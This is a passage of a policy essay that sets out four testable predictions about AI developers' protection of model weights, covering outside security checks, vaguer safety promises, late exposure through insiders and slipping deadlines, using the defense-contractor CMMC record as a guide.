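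### Four predictions

If the contractor record is a good guide, four things should happen over the next few years. The thresholds below are judgment calls, set so that each prediction could turn out right or wrong.

| Prediction | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The first outside checks of weight security find large gaps | At least four of the first six companies lack a protection they had described, or testers reach the weights with fewer resources than the company said it could resist | At most one of the six does, and the assessors chose what to examine |
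| Promises drift toward wording that cannot be false | The same companies' frameworks contain fewer checkable statements in 2028 than in 2025 | The number stays level or rises |
| Exposure comes late and through insiders | Most known misstatements come out more than a year afterward, through current or former staff | Auditors, regulators or the companies reveal most of them within a year |
| Deadlines slip | Companies and agencies complete fewer than half of their dated duties, in substance, within three months of the date | They complete at least three-quarters |

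The contractor record suggests that AI developers will have large security gaps. The 2019 Pentagon audit found deficiencies at all nine contractors whose networks it tested. AI developers will probably do better on passwords and patching, so their gaps are more likely to be in monitoring, contractors' accounts and limits on staff access.

The evidence is indirect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is only weak reassurance, because a skilled thief would try to leave no trace and a developer might not announce a theft it discovered. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The group could use the model, which is much less serious than copying it, but the incident suggests that outside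 accounts are a weak point. CAISI and its British counterpart have also found safety problems in unreleased models, which developers then fixed, so outsiders with access can find problems that companies miss.

Testing six companies would give some evidence of how common large gaps are. If 70 percent of developers had a large gap, the chance of finding large gaps in at least four of the six would be 74 percent. If only 30 percent did, the chance would be 7 percent. A clean result would be harder to interpret, because testers failing to reach the weights in a few weeks doesn't show that a state agency would fail in a year. The Accord's first audits may not test this prediction, since they need not cover theft.

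AI developers may start making vaguer promises. Defense contractors couldn't soften their cybersecurity standard because the Pentagon wrote it. AI developers write most of their own promises, and California now punishes materially false statements about those promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less or to be less precise.

Some AI developers' promises were worded loosely enough from the start that they were hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that would adopt protections for its weights "if and when" it saw evidence that its models had certain dangerous abilities, and would "eventually" make theft difficult for states. The developer decides when the condition is met, and "eventually" sets no deadline. The 2023 White House pledges had a similar loophole. Where they mentioned particular models, they applied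 only to those more powerful than the company's best at the time, according to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

These examples predate California's law, so they show that vague promises are common, but not that they are becoming more common. The EU's code encourages specific promises by asking signatories to name the attackers they plan to stop. The fairest test of whether promises are becoming vaguer is to have two people count the checkable statements in successive versions of each document without knowing the dates. They would count "two employees must approve any copy of the weights" but not "we use robust controls."

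**Late exposure through insiders.** Whistleblowers started the cases behind nine of the eleven defense settlements, and those cases took two to seven years to settle. AI employees have less incentive to report, because California protects them from retaliation but gives them no share of a penalty. They may therefore expose problems less often, and may do so through journalists more often than through courts.

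The best-known early case fits the pattern but supports it only partly, because it involved a break-in rather than a false statement about security. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the company's technology. The public learned of it in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it, citing people with knowledge of the incident. From 2027, California's yearly summary of employees' disclosures will give some idea of whether insiders are using the legal route, but not of how many stayed silent.

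This prediction is also the one that regular audits could most easily keep from coming true. If an outside assessor visited every year with full access, a false claim would usually last months instead of years.

CMMC took about six years to get from an act of Congress to defense contracts. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Section 1513 sets no deadline for implementing its requirements. At CMMC's pace, those requirements would reach contracts in late 2031, when today's most valuable model weights will probably be long out of date.

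The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the June date for the Pentagon's progress report on Section 1513 had passed, but did not say whether the department had delivered it. A related review of how the department secures its AI was due by August 31, according to the Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

Laws with a fixed starting date have mostly taken effect on time so far, which is evidence against this prediction. But the contractors' 2017 deadline also arrived on time, and many companies met it with a plan instead of a secure network. The useful date for the Accord is therefore the day an auditor delivers its first findings, not December 31.
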